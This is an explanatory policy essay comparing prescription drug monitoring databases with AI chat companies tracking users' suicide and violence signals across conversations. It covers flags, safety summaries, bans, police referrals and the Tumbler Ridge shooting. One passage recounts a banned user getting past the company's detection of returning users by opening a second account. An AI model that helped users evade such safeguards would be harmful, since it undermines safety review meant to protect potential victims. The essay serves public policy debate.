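# Should AI Assistants Track Risk Signals Across Conversations? The Evidence from Prescription Drug Monitoring

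## How prescription monitoring works and how chat tracking compares

A prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) is a US state database of the controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers, that pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. Doctors and pharmacists check it to see what a patient has obtained elsewhere. States built these databases because the sign of trouble was often a combination of prescriptions that no single doctor could see.

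Companies that run AI chat assistants face a similar problem. A person's warning signs of suicide or violence may be spread across many conversations, each unremarkable on its own. Some companies have begun cross-conversation tracking, which means keeping safety-relevant information from one conversation and using it in a later one or in a decision about the account. People disagree about whether they should. The drug databases offer decades of experience with a comparable approach, and researchers have studied their effects on prescribing, overdoses and patients. How relevant that evidence is to chat tracking depends on how closely the two systems resemble each other.

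### One reasonable request at a time

Suppose a man with back pain asks a doctor for a month's supply of oxycodone, an opioid. His complaint is plausible, so the doctor prescribes it. Over the next two weeks, the man gets the same prescription from four more doctors, none of whom knows about the others. Each doctor may have practised good medicine. Only someone who could see all five prescriptions would know that he has collected five months' worth of opioids in about two weeks and may be addicted or selling them.

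Doctor shopping means getting overlapping prescriptions from several prescribers who do not know of one another. Researchers usually measure it by counting a patient's prescribers. Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, tracked the share of opioid users with five or more, which they call a common marker. They cite a federal audit that found 2% of people on Medicare, the public insurance for elderly and disabled Americans, met that threshold in 2008 for opioids and other frequently abused drugs. Five is a convention. Griggs, Weiner and Feldman (2015) point out in *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* that there is no agreed threshold for questionable behavior, so each agency or clinician has to pick one.

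Doctor shopping was also only part of the opioid problem. Griggs and colleagues review studies that link it to between 21% and 32% of prescription overdose deaths. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, reports that 53% of people who misused prescription painkillers in 2016 got them from a friend or relative. Even a complete pharmacy record would not show those transfers.

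### What happens to one prescription

When a pharmacy dispenses a monitored drug, it must report the prescription to the state. A prescription that the patient never fills leaves no record. State rules specify what the report must include. For the most tightly restricted drugs that doctors may prescribe, the California Code of Regulations' *Implementation of Electronic Monitoring of Schedule II Prescriptions* lists the patient's full name, address, gender and date of birth, and the number that the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) assigns to the prescriber.

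The next step is the upload, which used to be slow. When Griggs and colleagues wrote, an entry in Massachusetts could take up to three weeks to appear, longer than the two weeks our man with back pain needed. The review *Opioid deprescribing* notes that programs now often work in real time.

The next doctor logs in and searches by the patient's name and date of birth. The search works only if the patient gave those details correctly, the first doctor wrote them correctly, and the pharmacy and the next doctor typed them correctly. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a wrong report. Prescribers can also be misidentified, because trainee doctors often prescribe under their hospital's DEA number and the database then lists the hospital instead of the doctor. When two doctors at the same clinic treat the same patient, the database shows them as unrelated prescribers.

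Prescription monitoring databases don't show every prescription. Federal privacy rules generally stop drug treatment programs that receive federal assistance from reporting the methadone they dispense unless the patient consents. A prescription from another state appears only if the two states exchange data. The Congressional Research Service counted 43 states that were exchanging data in some form by September 2017.

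In the last step, the doctor decides whether to prescribe. A history with one prescriber may reassure the doctor, while a history with several prescribers or an unusually large quantity may lead the doctor to refuse. The database doesn't block prescriptions or record the reasons behind a patient's history. The doctor has to work out whether a patient with five prescribers is addicted, selling pills, or in pain and without a regular doctor.

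In some states, the program searches its own records for suspicious patterns and sends unsolicited reports, which are alerts to prescribers, pharmacists or authorities who have not asked for them. Other states made these reports illegal, so for years the same pattern of prescriptions could trigger a letter to the doctor in one state but not in a neighboring one.

### From police files to a duty to look

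Early paper systems for monitoring prescriptions served mainly to supply reports to law enforcement, according to *Optimal Implementation of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs in the Emergency Department*. New York required numbered, state-issued forms for certain drugs early in the twentieth century. The Congressional Research Service dates the law to 1914, while the Office of Justice Programs' *History of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* dates it to 1918 and says the state dropped it after three years. California started a lasting program around 1940, which required doctors to write prescriptions for highly restricted drugs on triplicate forms. The doctor and the pharmacy each kept a copy, and the third went by mail to the state department of justice, according to Droz's *The Evolution of PDMPs*. Eight more states had set up programs by 1988.

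Carbon copies kept in government files were little help to a doctor seeing a patient. The forms still changed what doctors did, though not always as the states intended. Studies of the paper programs found that many prescribers never ordered the forms, so they could not prescribe the drugs even to patients who needed them.

Prescription monitoring programs had electronic databases by 1990, and pharmacists and clinicians began to use them. Federal grants followed in 2002, and the programs moved online. By February 2018 all 50 states had a program, most of them run by a pharmacy board or health department. Doctors gained access unevenly, as some states barred them from searching the database and others let them look up only existing patients.

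Most doctors who had access to a prescription database did not use it. In the first year of Florida's voluntary program, fewer than one physician in ten created a login. Two years after Rhode Island opened its database to prescribers, officials estimated that doctors consulted it for about 10% of prescriptions. Physicians complained about the paperwork, interference in their practice, and the difficulty of interpreting a prescribing history without other context.

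States responded with mandates, known in the research literature as "must-access" programs, that require prescribers to check the database before prescribing. When New York's took effect in 2013, daily queries rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000. By 2018, 41 states had some form of mandate, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *When Are Prescribers Required to Use Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs*. California's required a check before the first prescription and another every four months, as Consumer Watchdog's *California Acts to Stem Opioid Overprescribing and Prevent Overdose Deaths* described it on the day it began. Nevada, Delaware and Ohio at first required a check only if the doctor already had reason to suspect the patient, even though the database is meant to reveal what a single visit cannot. Kentucky and New York required a check whether or not the doctor was suspicious.

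### What information a chat assistant has

The information available to a chat assistant or the company behind it includes the current conversation, saved memory and account history. The model works from the text of the current conversation when it answers. Saved memory carries facts about the user from one chat to the next, mostly to make answers more personal. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* mentions that parents who link their account to a teenager's can manage ChatGPT's memory setting. Account history is what the company still stores of earlier conversations, and the model may not be given any of it when it answers.

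The remaining kind is the flag, a mark that an automated system puts on a message, conversation or account to signal possible danger. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lists several sources of flags in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" or "no threat"), reasoning models, blocklists, and tools that compare files with digital fingerprints of known material. Trained staff then assess what the system has flagged, using the surrounding conversation and patterns of behavior over time.

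A human reviewer may see weeks of history that the model lacks, but only after a flag, and usually after the model has answered. The model has the full current conversation but may have no record of last week's. OpenAI's safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes about earlier safety-relevant context, are an attempt to give the model some of that history when it answers.

A flag also differs from a PDMP entry because it involves judgment from the start. The entry records that a pharmacy dispensed certain pills on a certain date. It can be mistyped, but it isn't interpreted until a doctor reads the list. A flag is already an interpretation, since it comes from a classifier's estimate of what someone's words meant. Five flags could therefore be one misunderstanding of the same unfinished novel, repeated five times by the same classifier, whereas five PDMP entries represent five bottles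 of pills.

### Five levels of aggregation

"Tracking" can mean very different things depending on how much a company joins together.

The narrowest level of tracking is within a single conversation. A question about how many tablets are in a packet is more worrying after an hour of talk about hopelessness. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the company's model to take such earlier signs into account. Few people object to this, since a human listener would do the same.

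Tracking across one account connects separate conversations. Safety summaries and some of the penalties operate at this level. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence. If that happens several times, the company may pause the account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). In the same announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's ordinary answers will be more conservative with information that a person could misuse if recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI did not define a warning sign, according to *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a summary of the post by Bot Mutiny, a small news site.

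One person may have several accounts, and linking them is an additional step. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. To do this, it has to work out which accounts belong to the same person. Prescription monitoring does something similar by matching names and birth dates, but chat services have no pharmacist who might ask for a driving licence.

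Joining records across companies is rarer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a threat report from February 2026, gives a reason to do it: people running covert operations may use different AI models at different stages, so one company may hold only part of the record. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs a working example called Lantern, which covers only child sexual exploitation, not suicide or threats of violence. The group's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* describes how a company that detects such exploitation can pass a signal, such as an account or a web address, to other members. The Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* credits Lantern with action against 31,504 accounts that year.

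At the widest level, government gets access. Officials can demand data, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026. A company can also volunteer data in a referral, which means passing information about a user to police or another outside body. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has also made a referral, and *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Florida woman now faces a felony charge.

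The law requires competing pharmacies to report to a single PDMP database. A state agency runs it, and in many states police can consult it under certain conditions. A chat company that tracks its own users is doing something much smaller, like a single pharmacy keeping its own records. If the man with back pain filled two of his five prescriptions at one pharmacy, its records would show only those two.

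A single AI company should expect less of whatever benefit PDMPs have had from catching people who spread their requests around. The company sees only its own conversations, and a user who wants to avoid notice can open a different assistant. But someone who confides in one assistant every night for months leaves a far more intimate record there, in their own words, than any pharmacy holds. The drug studies provide little evidence about monitoring records this intimate.

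### Where the parts correspond

| Prescription monitoring | Chat | Where the match weakens or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled drug | Answer | A legal schedule lists the drugs; no such list exists for answers |
| Prescriber | Conversation | Doctors are independent of one another; the same company runs every conversation |
| Patient | Account | One person can have several accounts, and a family can share one |
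| Record of dispensing | Flag | The record states an event; the flag is a guess about meaning |
| Shared state database | **No match** for suicide or violence | Lantern covers child sexual exploitation only |
| Doctor's query | Safety summary or staff review | The company chooses when to look and what to keep |
| Unsolicited report to a doctor | **No match** | A referral goes to police and an alert may go to a parent; neither is treating the user |
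| Overdose | Suicide, violence or other harm | The drug causes the overdose; the answer may have played no part in the harm |

The difference in the last row is the biggest problem for the comparison. A doctor who declines to prescribe oxycodone withholds a drug that could kill the patient. An assistant that declines to answer sometimes withholds a means of harm, but often it withholds only information available elsewhere, or a conversation that was helping the person. Harm is also much harder to count with chat tracking. Buchmueller and Carey could find opioid poisonings in Medicare's medical claims, but no comparable register connects suicides or assaults to what someone typed the week before.

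### How researchers measure the effect of a database

Much of the better evidence on PDMPs comes from difference-in-differences studies, which compare the change in places that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in places that did not.

In an invented example, State A passes a mandate to check, and its share of opioid patients with five or more prescribers falls from 2.0% to 1.4%. In neighboring State B, which passed no mandate, the share also falls, from 1.8% to 1.6%, perhaps because doctors everywhere were growing more careful. State B's drop of 0.2 percentage points serves as an estimate of how much State A's share would have fallen without the mandate. Subtracting it from State A's drop of 0.6 points gives an estimated effect of 0.4 points.

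The estimate depends on the assumption that the two states would otherwise have moved in parallel. If State A had also closed its worst pain clinics that year, the estimate would include the effect of those closures. Buchmueller and Carey, who compared ten mandate states with others between 2007 and 2013, therefore checked whether the two groups were already diverging before the laws began and whether other opioid policies took effect at the same time. They found that mandates reduced doctor shopping, while databases without mandates had no measurable effect.

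There is less evidence for chat tracking than for prescription monitoring. OpenAI's published results on cross-conversation context come from internal tests on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. Those tests can show that the model answers differently, but not that anyone was safer as a result. A company could turn tracking on for a random half of its accounts and compare outcomes, and so learn more than the states ever did about prescription monitoring. The harms are rare, though, so it would need a great many accounts, as well as some way of learning what happened to the users.

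### Three positions

Supporters of tracking argue that an assistant that starts fresh with every conversation will miss dangers that appear only across several, so companies should keep risk signals and connect them. Opponents argue that dangerous users are so rare, and their words so easily misread, that a connected record will mostly flag harmless people and lead everyone else to keep quiet. Others would let a company carry a short factual note from one conversation to the next, for a limited time and only when the danger is serious, so that the assistant can respond more carefully without anyone building a file on the user.

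## The case for tracking risk across conversations

The argument for tracking has four premises. First, some dangers are visible only in a pattern across conversations. Second, an assistant that forgets each conversation will miss that pattern. Third, the company that runs the assistant already has the records that would reveal it. Fourth, anyone who has information that could prevent a grave harm has a duty to use it. A reader could accept the first three premises but not the fourth, or accept the fourth but doubt that it requires tracking.

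### The argument from scattered signals

Suppose a woman asks an assistant on Monday how to find a new home for her dog. On Thursday she asks whether her life insurance would pay her sister directly. The next week she wants help writing birthday letters to her son, one for each year until he turns eighteen. A good assistant would help with any one of these requests, but a friend who had heard all three would ask her if she was all right.

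OpenAI accepts this much, writing in its statement on community safety that a message "may seem harmless on its own" while a pattern across conversations suggests something more concerning. A worrying pattern can also have an innocent explanation, and the woman may only be preparing for a risky operation. Supporters can grant this objection, since the friend wouldn't call the police either. She would ask the woman about it, which would do little harm if the answer turned out to be surgery.

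The second premise is that an assistant with no memory of earlier conversations responds to a user's tenth warning sign as if it were the first. Even if that response is kind and includes a helpline number, someone who has already read the number nine times probably needs something else.

The third premise is that the record already exists. States had to build their drug databases and require pharmacies by law to report to them, whereas a chat company that stores account history has nothing new to collect. Critics answer that people who let a company store their old chats have not agreed to have them searched for signs of danger. Supporters reply that companies already search, since OpenAI's reviewers look at a flagged user's past behavior. They think it would be odd to consult the woman's history when deciding whether to ban her but not when deciding how to talk to her.

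### From holding a record to a duty to use it

The last premise is moral, and lawyers are now arguing it in court. Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, says OpenAI had a legal duty to act on warnings about the shooter's ChatGPT account. As McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, Stacey relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He maintains that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter.

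OpenAI's lawyers replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That may win in court, but it does little to answer the moral argument, because a therapist's duty seems to come from what she knows and could prevent, whatever license she holds. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defense is more serious because a duty to use decisive information applies only if the information is decisive.

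Some proposals narrow the duty for this reason. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarizes one from New York University, under which companies would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence after human review. Companies would have discretion over less certain cases and no general duty to monitor.

That proposal exposes a gap in the argument, because a duty to act on what you know doesn't by itself create a duty to find out more. A therapist must respond to a threat that her patient makes in her office, but it doesn't follow that she must search his diaries for others. Supporters of tracking need to justify this further duty. They argue that if a company must act only on what it has noticed, the easiest way to comply is to notice less. States faced a milder version of this problem with prescription databases, which most doctors didn't check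 until mandates required them to.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge. According to one family's complaint, as reported by the Colorado broadcaster KRDO, the flagged conversations were about gun violence and went on for several days. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police.

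*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson PC, the law firm that now represents many of the victims, cites press reports that roughly a dozen employees looked at the account and that some wanted to contact Canadian police. The company's leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account without telling law enforcement. It later said the case had not met its threshold for referral, and it told a Canadian newspaper that referring users too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

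Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that the public relations and policy team, under Chris Lehane, made the decision, overruling the safety staff. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" to say Lehane had any part in it (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

Van Rootselaar opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. On February 10, 2026, at age 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. About two dozen other people were hurt.

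Sixteen days later, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, to explain what had happened. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in the shooter's first account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who came back missed the second account. The company discovered that account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

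O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account to police if the company discovered it today. OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria to cover users who pose a danger without discussing a target, a method and a time. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated systems should be. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized to the town for not alerting law enforcement.

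### What tracking could have changed

Cross-conversation tracking would not have changed the decision in June 2025. The system had already caught the first account, and the people who read several days of its conversations still disagreed about how to respond. In the drug example, this is like a doctor who looks up the man with back pain, sees his five prescribers, and sends him away without calling anyone. A better database would not have made the doctor call. OpenAI has since changed its threshold for a referral, which a company can lower without connecting more conversations than it does now.

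The second account is different because OpenAI held both records and failed to connect them. If it had linked them, it could have closed the new account. It would also have learned that the ban had not deterred her, which the first account could not show. That might have tipped a decision that had divided its staff.

The chats themselves may even have linked the two accounts. Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, reviewed large parts of the shooter's chat history. Vennavally-Rao (2026) writes in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that, according to Follman's reporting, the shooter told ChatGPT on the second account what had happened to the first. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account and got no answer.

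A record could also have let OpenAI review closed cases under its new referral criteria. O'Leary dates the work on those criteria to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have adopted some of them before the attack. If it did, such a review might have turned up the June account. Prescription databases allow this kind of review because old entries are still available when someone changes their mind about which patterns are suspicious.

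It is much harder to say whether any of this would have prevented the attack. She could have opened a third account or used another company's assistant, and nothing public suggests that she needed ChatGPT to carry out the attack. The police also knew of her already. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that authorities had dealt with her several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. A call from OpenAI might have led officers to act, or it might have added little to what they already knew.

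Outsiders can't settle the question because most of the evidence is closed. OpenAI is trying to keep the shooter's messages sealed in the California lawsuits. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has also gone to court to fight an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents. Even the shooter's full chat logs would not show how many similar accounts reviewers saw that summer whose owners went on to hurt nobody.

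### How far the supporters go

Few people who cite Tumbler Ridge are asking for tracking across conversations. Canadian ministers met OpenAI and asked for a direct line to police, which O'Leary promised in her letter two days later. In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies. The bill also calls for crisis protocols in cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Such a protocol could operate entirely within a single conversation.

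British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the federal bill fell short of what the province had asked for. After Follman's article appeared in September, she requested changes to the Criminal Code that would make it easier to hold AI companies and the people who run them accountable (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026). Because these changes concern punishment after the fact, they would give companies a strong motive to track users but would not require them to.

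In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief addressed to two Canadian ministers, Owen and Hayes share only part of this view. They stress that OpenAI's systems flagged the shooter's conversations several times and that no Canadian regulator had the power to examine what the company did next. They want independent enforcement, mandatory risk assessments and openness about safety protocols. But they warn against putting reporting first, because it raises privacy and constitutional problems and draws attention away from how companies design chatbots. Their proposals don't require companies to link one conversation to the next.

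The plaintiffs argue for the strongest duty to act. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting, from families, survivors, the province and the school district. Their main claim is that staff saw a credible threat and the company should have called the police. That claim again does not depend on tracking, but their claim about the second account does. Edelson PC (2026) summarizes the complaints as alleging that OpenAI "again did nothing" when the same conversations resumed there. OpenAI says it didn't know about that account until after the attack. If that is true, the plaintiffs must be arguing that it should have known, and a company can only meet that standard by linking its users' accounts.

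Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the danger of letting companies regulate themselves when the law could require them to report violent threats.

### A registry shared between companies

Some dangers may be visible only across several conversations, and those conversations may be with different companies' assistants. A person might discuss a grievance with one company's assistant and weapons with another's. The most ambitious form of tracking would therefore be a registry shared by all the companies, which would also be the closest counterpart to a PDMP. The idea seems to have no prominent advocate so far. O'Leary offered to work with other companies on best practices for referrals, which falls well short of pooling records. But the reasoning behind tracking across conversations also supports a registry, and companies can already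 exchange signals about child sexual exploitation through Lantern.

In a registry for violence, a company that bans someone for apparently planning an attack might file an entry with the date, the type of danger, and whether a human reviewer confirmed the flag. The entry would also include an identifier, such as a scrambled phone number, but none of the conversation. If another company's system later flagged one of its own users, a reviewer there would search the registry, much as a doctor searches a PDMP before prescribing, and a match would be a reason to look more closely. A stricter version would check every new account when it opens.

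The main objection is that an entry would pass along one company's guess, so a mistaken ban would follow someone to every assistant they tried. Supporters could answer that companies should enter only confirmed cases, that entries should expire, and that people should be able to appeal them, as OpenAI's users can already appeal bans.

Identifying users is the harder problem. Both of the shooter's known accounts were with OpenAI, so a shared registry would have added nothing to the company's own records. Yet OpenAI did not connect the accounts until it had her name. Another company, with perhaps only an email address, could hardly have done better. PDMPs match people by name and birth date. For a chat registry to match them as well, companies would probably have to require proof of identity from everyone before letting them use an assistant.

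## The case against tracking risk across conversations

Opponents of tracking can agree that a pattern sometimes reveals a danger that no single message does. They object that, to find the pattern, a company has to keep notes on many people who aren't dangerous.

A system that looks for worrying patterns across conversations could find one in the chat history of each of these three users. A crime novelist spends months asking an assistant how a poisoner might avoid suspicion and what a detective would check first. A nurse asks about lethal doses of morphine and insulin because her job requires her to know which doses are dangerous. A man who has had suicidal thoughts on and off for fifteen years, but has never acted on them, talks to the assistant on bad nights.

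Most published criticism of chatbot monitoring is about police reports and court orders, so much of it applies to cross-conversation tracking only if the record can leave the company.

### Confidentiality

People tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or violent fantasies partly because they expect no consequences. If the company keeps a record of what they said, there may be consequences, perhaps much later. Some people will therefore keep these thoughts to themselves, and the assistant won't be able to help them.

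The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, writes that people who lack privacy protections would be "chilled" when they turn to AI to learn, express themselves or look for help. Its examples of sensitive prompts include how to get abortion pills and how to escape an abusive relationship. Diab, a Canadian law professor, predicts in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that users who fear being reported to the police for what they type will hold back in sensitive conversations or stop having them. JCCF (2026), a Canadian civil liberties group, raises the same concern about people who are not in distress and use AI for "testing ideas, drafting arguments, and exploring doubts."

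The man with suicidal thoughts has the most to lose if these critics are right. He isn't planning to act on them, and on a bad night he wants to say how he feels without prompting anyone to intervene. If he thinks his words might bring police to his door, he may say only that he is tired. The nurse would hardly be affected, since she asked a technical question and confided nothing.

The best reply is that confidentiality doesn't require forgetting. A therapist keeps notes, and her patients still confide in her, partly because she remembers what they said last time. The man might be glad not to start over on every bad night.

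Critics answer that the law protects a therapist's notes but not a chatbot's. Christakis (2026) explains in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that the law treats a chatbot conversation as an ordinary record, even when the same words would be protected in a consulting room. The comparison with a therapist therefore works only if the company can tell the man which people will see the note and keep that promise.

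OpenAI has made some promises of this kind. TechIssuesToday reports that the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to police "at this time," citing how private the chats are and the harm that police wellness checks can do. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that may notify a friend or relative, but only one the user has chosen. These promises address much of the man's fear if he knows about them, but many users don't. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger that followed when OpenAI disclosed, in the middle of a long blog post, that it scanned conversations and could report threats against others.

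### Expansion of purpose

Other critics worry about the words "at this time", because the company that holds the record can change its rules and a court can override them. Police, litigants and advertisers all have reasons to want a record of what people confess to a chatbot, so a note that a company writes to help someone may end up harming them.

Lawyers have already obtained chats on a large scale. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give twenty million ChatGPT conversations to its opponents in a copyright case. Christakis reports that within three months the demand had grown to more than a hundred million conversations, stripped of identifying details and mostly from people with no connection to the suit. A court also ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that users had deleted, on the theory, which EFF called "simply false," that people who delete their chats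 are probably hiding copyright infringement.

An opponent in a divorce or a dispute with an employer can also demand an ordinary person's chats. If a patient on the nurse's ward died unexpectedly and the family sued, a note saying that the nurse had repeatedly asked about lethal doses would look terrible in court, even though she asked so that she would never give one.

Police may not need a suspect. Christakis describes a "reverse-prompt warrant," which would require a company to identify everyone who had typed a certain prompt. Safety notes could make such a search easier because the company would already have picked out the users who seemed dangerous, probably including the crime novelist.

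Governments could also require companies to report what they find. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the Canadian bill's vague duties and its fines of up to 3% of global revenue would lead companies to report harmless users as a precaution. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, fears that a duty to report would extend beyond chatbots. Technology companies also hold people's emails and stored documents, so the same standard would presumably cover "virtually all written expression." Geist would rather require companies to publish their policies and how many referrals they make.

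In the United States, a legal duty to report might defeat its own purpose. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, argues in The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence, is there a duty to warn?* (2026) that companies required to report could legally become government agents. Their ordinary safety investigations might then count as unreasonable searches under the Constitution. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects legal experts to debate when companies must share data with police, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

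The concern that companies might use safety data commercially is more speculative. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of developers' privacy policies, found that all the companies it examined used chats to train their models by default. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organization, warns in its *January U.S. Newsletter* that advertising rewards companies for collecting more data. OpenAI says that safety summaries are not for general personalization, so the fear is that the company might use them differently under later management or financial pressure.

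The history of PDMPs offers some support for the concern that risk tracking will expand. *Dosing Discrimination* (Oliva, 2022), a law review article critical of the databases, recounts how they spread from the most tightly restricted drugs to less dangerous ones. Nebraska now records every prescription. Commercial software later began to turn the records into risk scores. OpenAI's safety summaries could widen in the same way. They now cover self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI has said it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

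Oliva objects that PDMPs were always "funded by and created for law enforcement" and that doctors came to rely on them later, which makes them a poor example of a health care record that police took over. Liz Chiarello, a sociologist interviewed in WHYY's *How opioid prescriptions are tracked and monitored by law enforcement*, argues that they blur the line between policing and health care. That is a reason to worry about a record that serves both, regardless of which used it first.

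Supporters reply that anyone who can demand a safety note can usually demand the conversation behind it. The company may not even be the main source of such conversations. In court cases that the Washington Post reviewed, chatbot transcripts often came from searches of users' own devices, according to the Daily Herald. Supporters can also argue that the way to prevent misuse is to restrict how the notes are used. EFF itself asks companies to insist on warrants, fight bulk demands in court and warn users before complying, and these safeguards would also protect safety notes.

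This reply works when a company keeps full histories anyway. It is weaker when a user deletes his chats but a note about them survives. It also doesn't account for how much easier it is to find and misuse a short note such as "possible risk of violence" than the months of conversation it came from.

### Speech is not a controlled drug

Some opponents reject the comparison with prescription monitoring altogether. A PDMP records legally restricted goods in fixed units. Oliva lists what every state collects, including the type of drug, the quantity and the number of days it should last. Sixty tablets from one pharmacy and thirty from another can therefore be added to make ninety. A chat record holds speech, nearly all of it lawful, and guesses about what someone meant by two bleak jokes and a question about bridges can't be added up to measure danger. On this view, what PDMPs have achieved is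 little evidence of whether tracking conversations would work.

Diab adds that OpenAI lacks the facts it would need to determine what a user's words mean. Threat assessors judge a person's intent and capability from their psychiatric history, criminal history and access to weapons. The police in Tumbler Ridge knew that there had been guns in the shooter's home, while OpenAI knew only what she had typed. Diab also points out that people ask chatbots every day for help with crime novels and violent games.

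Even an explicit statement can be hard to interpret. In April 2026 an armed French police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI had passed on a warning about the exchange. According to Particle News, police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked questions of an AI. He had a psychiatric history and was hospitalized involuntarily when he left custody. Opponents and supporters of monitoring could both cite this case, because a few typed sentences led to an armed raid, after which a sick man got treatment.

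In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, its own safety summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score may be quite good for summaries of rambling conversations, but their errors are harder to prove than errors in a pharmacy entry. If an entry lists sixty tablets and the bottle held thirty, the entry is wrong and anyone can check it. A note that a user "expressed interest in poisoning" may be partly accurate, and the novelist it describes has no comparable evidence to correct it.

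Critics of PDMPs would add that measuring drugs in fixed units has not guaranteed sound conclusions. In *Disability Discrimination by Clinical Algorithm*, Pendo and Oliva (2024) object that no federal agency or peer review has ever validated the databases, though states require doctors to use them. If databases that count pills are still open to that objection, systems that interpret conversations should have to meet a stricter standard.

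One reply from supporters is that society already asks institutions to act on ambiguous signs. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, notes that banks must flag transactions linked to money laundering and that health professionals must report patients who seem to pose a serious threat. It argues that no institution should set its own reporting standards when public safety is at risk. Diab answers that an AI company has to interpret language and predict behavior with far less information than those institutions have. That seems right for doctors, who can examine a patient and ask questions, but it is less clear for banks, which also have to guess the purpose of a transfer.

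The other reply is that more history makes words easier to interpret. Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator who wants companies to report violent threats, told the New York Times, in the article that The Star republished, that a search for "how to bomb" is "extremely cryptic" and that a chatbot conversation provides much more context. He accepts that fiction writers will still cause false positives. But a month of the novelist's chats would include a detective and a plot, and the nurse's would mention her shifts. Tracking could clear both of them if the record kept these innocent details along with the alarming ones, but a record that included the question about poison and left out the novel would be worse than none.

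More history would not clear the man with suicidal thoughts, because the assistant has already understood him correctly and is uncertain only about whether he will attempt suicide. The most reassuring fact about him is that he has gone fifteen years without an attempt, but an assistant would know this only if he had mentioned it and the record included it.

### Moving to a less careful assistant

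The last argument is that tracking could do harm even if a careful company does it well. Some users will dislike being tracked and leave, and they can easily find an assistant that doesn't track them. If companies that don't track users also take less care over their answers, the people who leave will get worse help than before. Total harm could then rise even as the careful company's own figures improved.

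The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in a policy study that PDMPs cut people off from legal prescriptions and "force them to switch to more dangerous illicit drugs," meaning heroin and fentanyl. Oliva makes a similar charge and adds that doctors who fear investigation abandon patients who need the medication.

A switch would harm some of the three users more than others. The novelist could move to another assistant in an afternoon and lose only her chat history. The nurse could look up her doses in a drug reference. But the man with suicidal thoughts might turn to a companion app that agrees with whatever he says, or stop talking to anyone.

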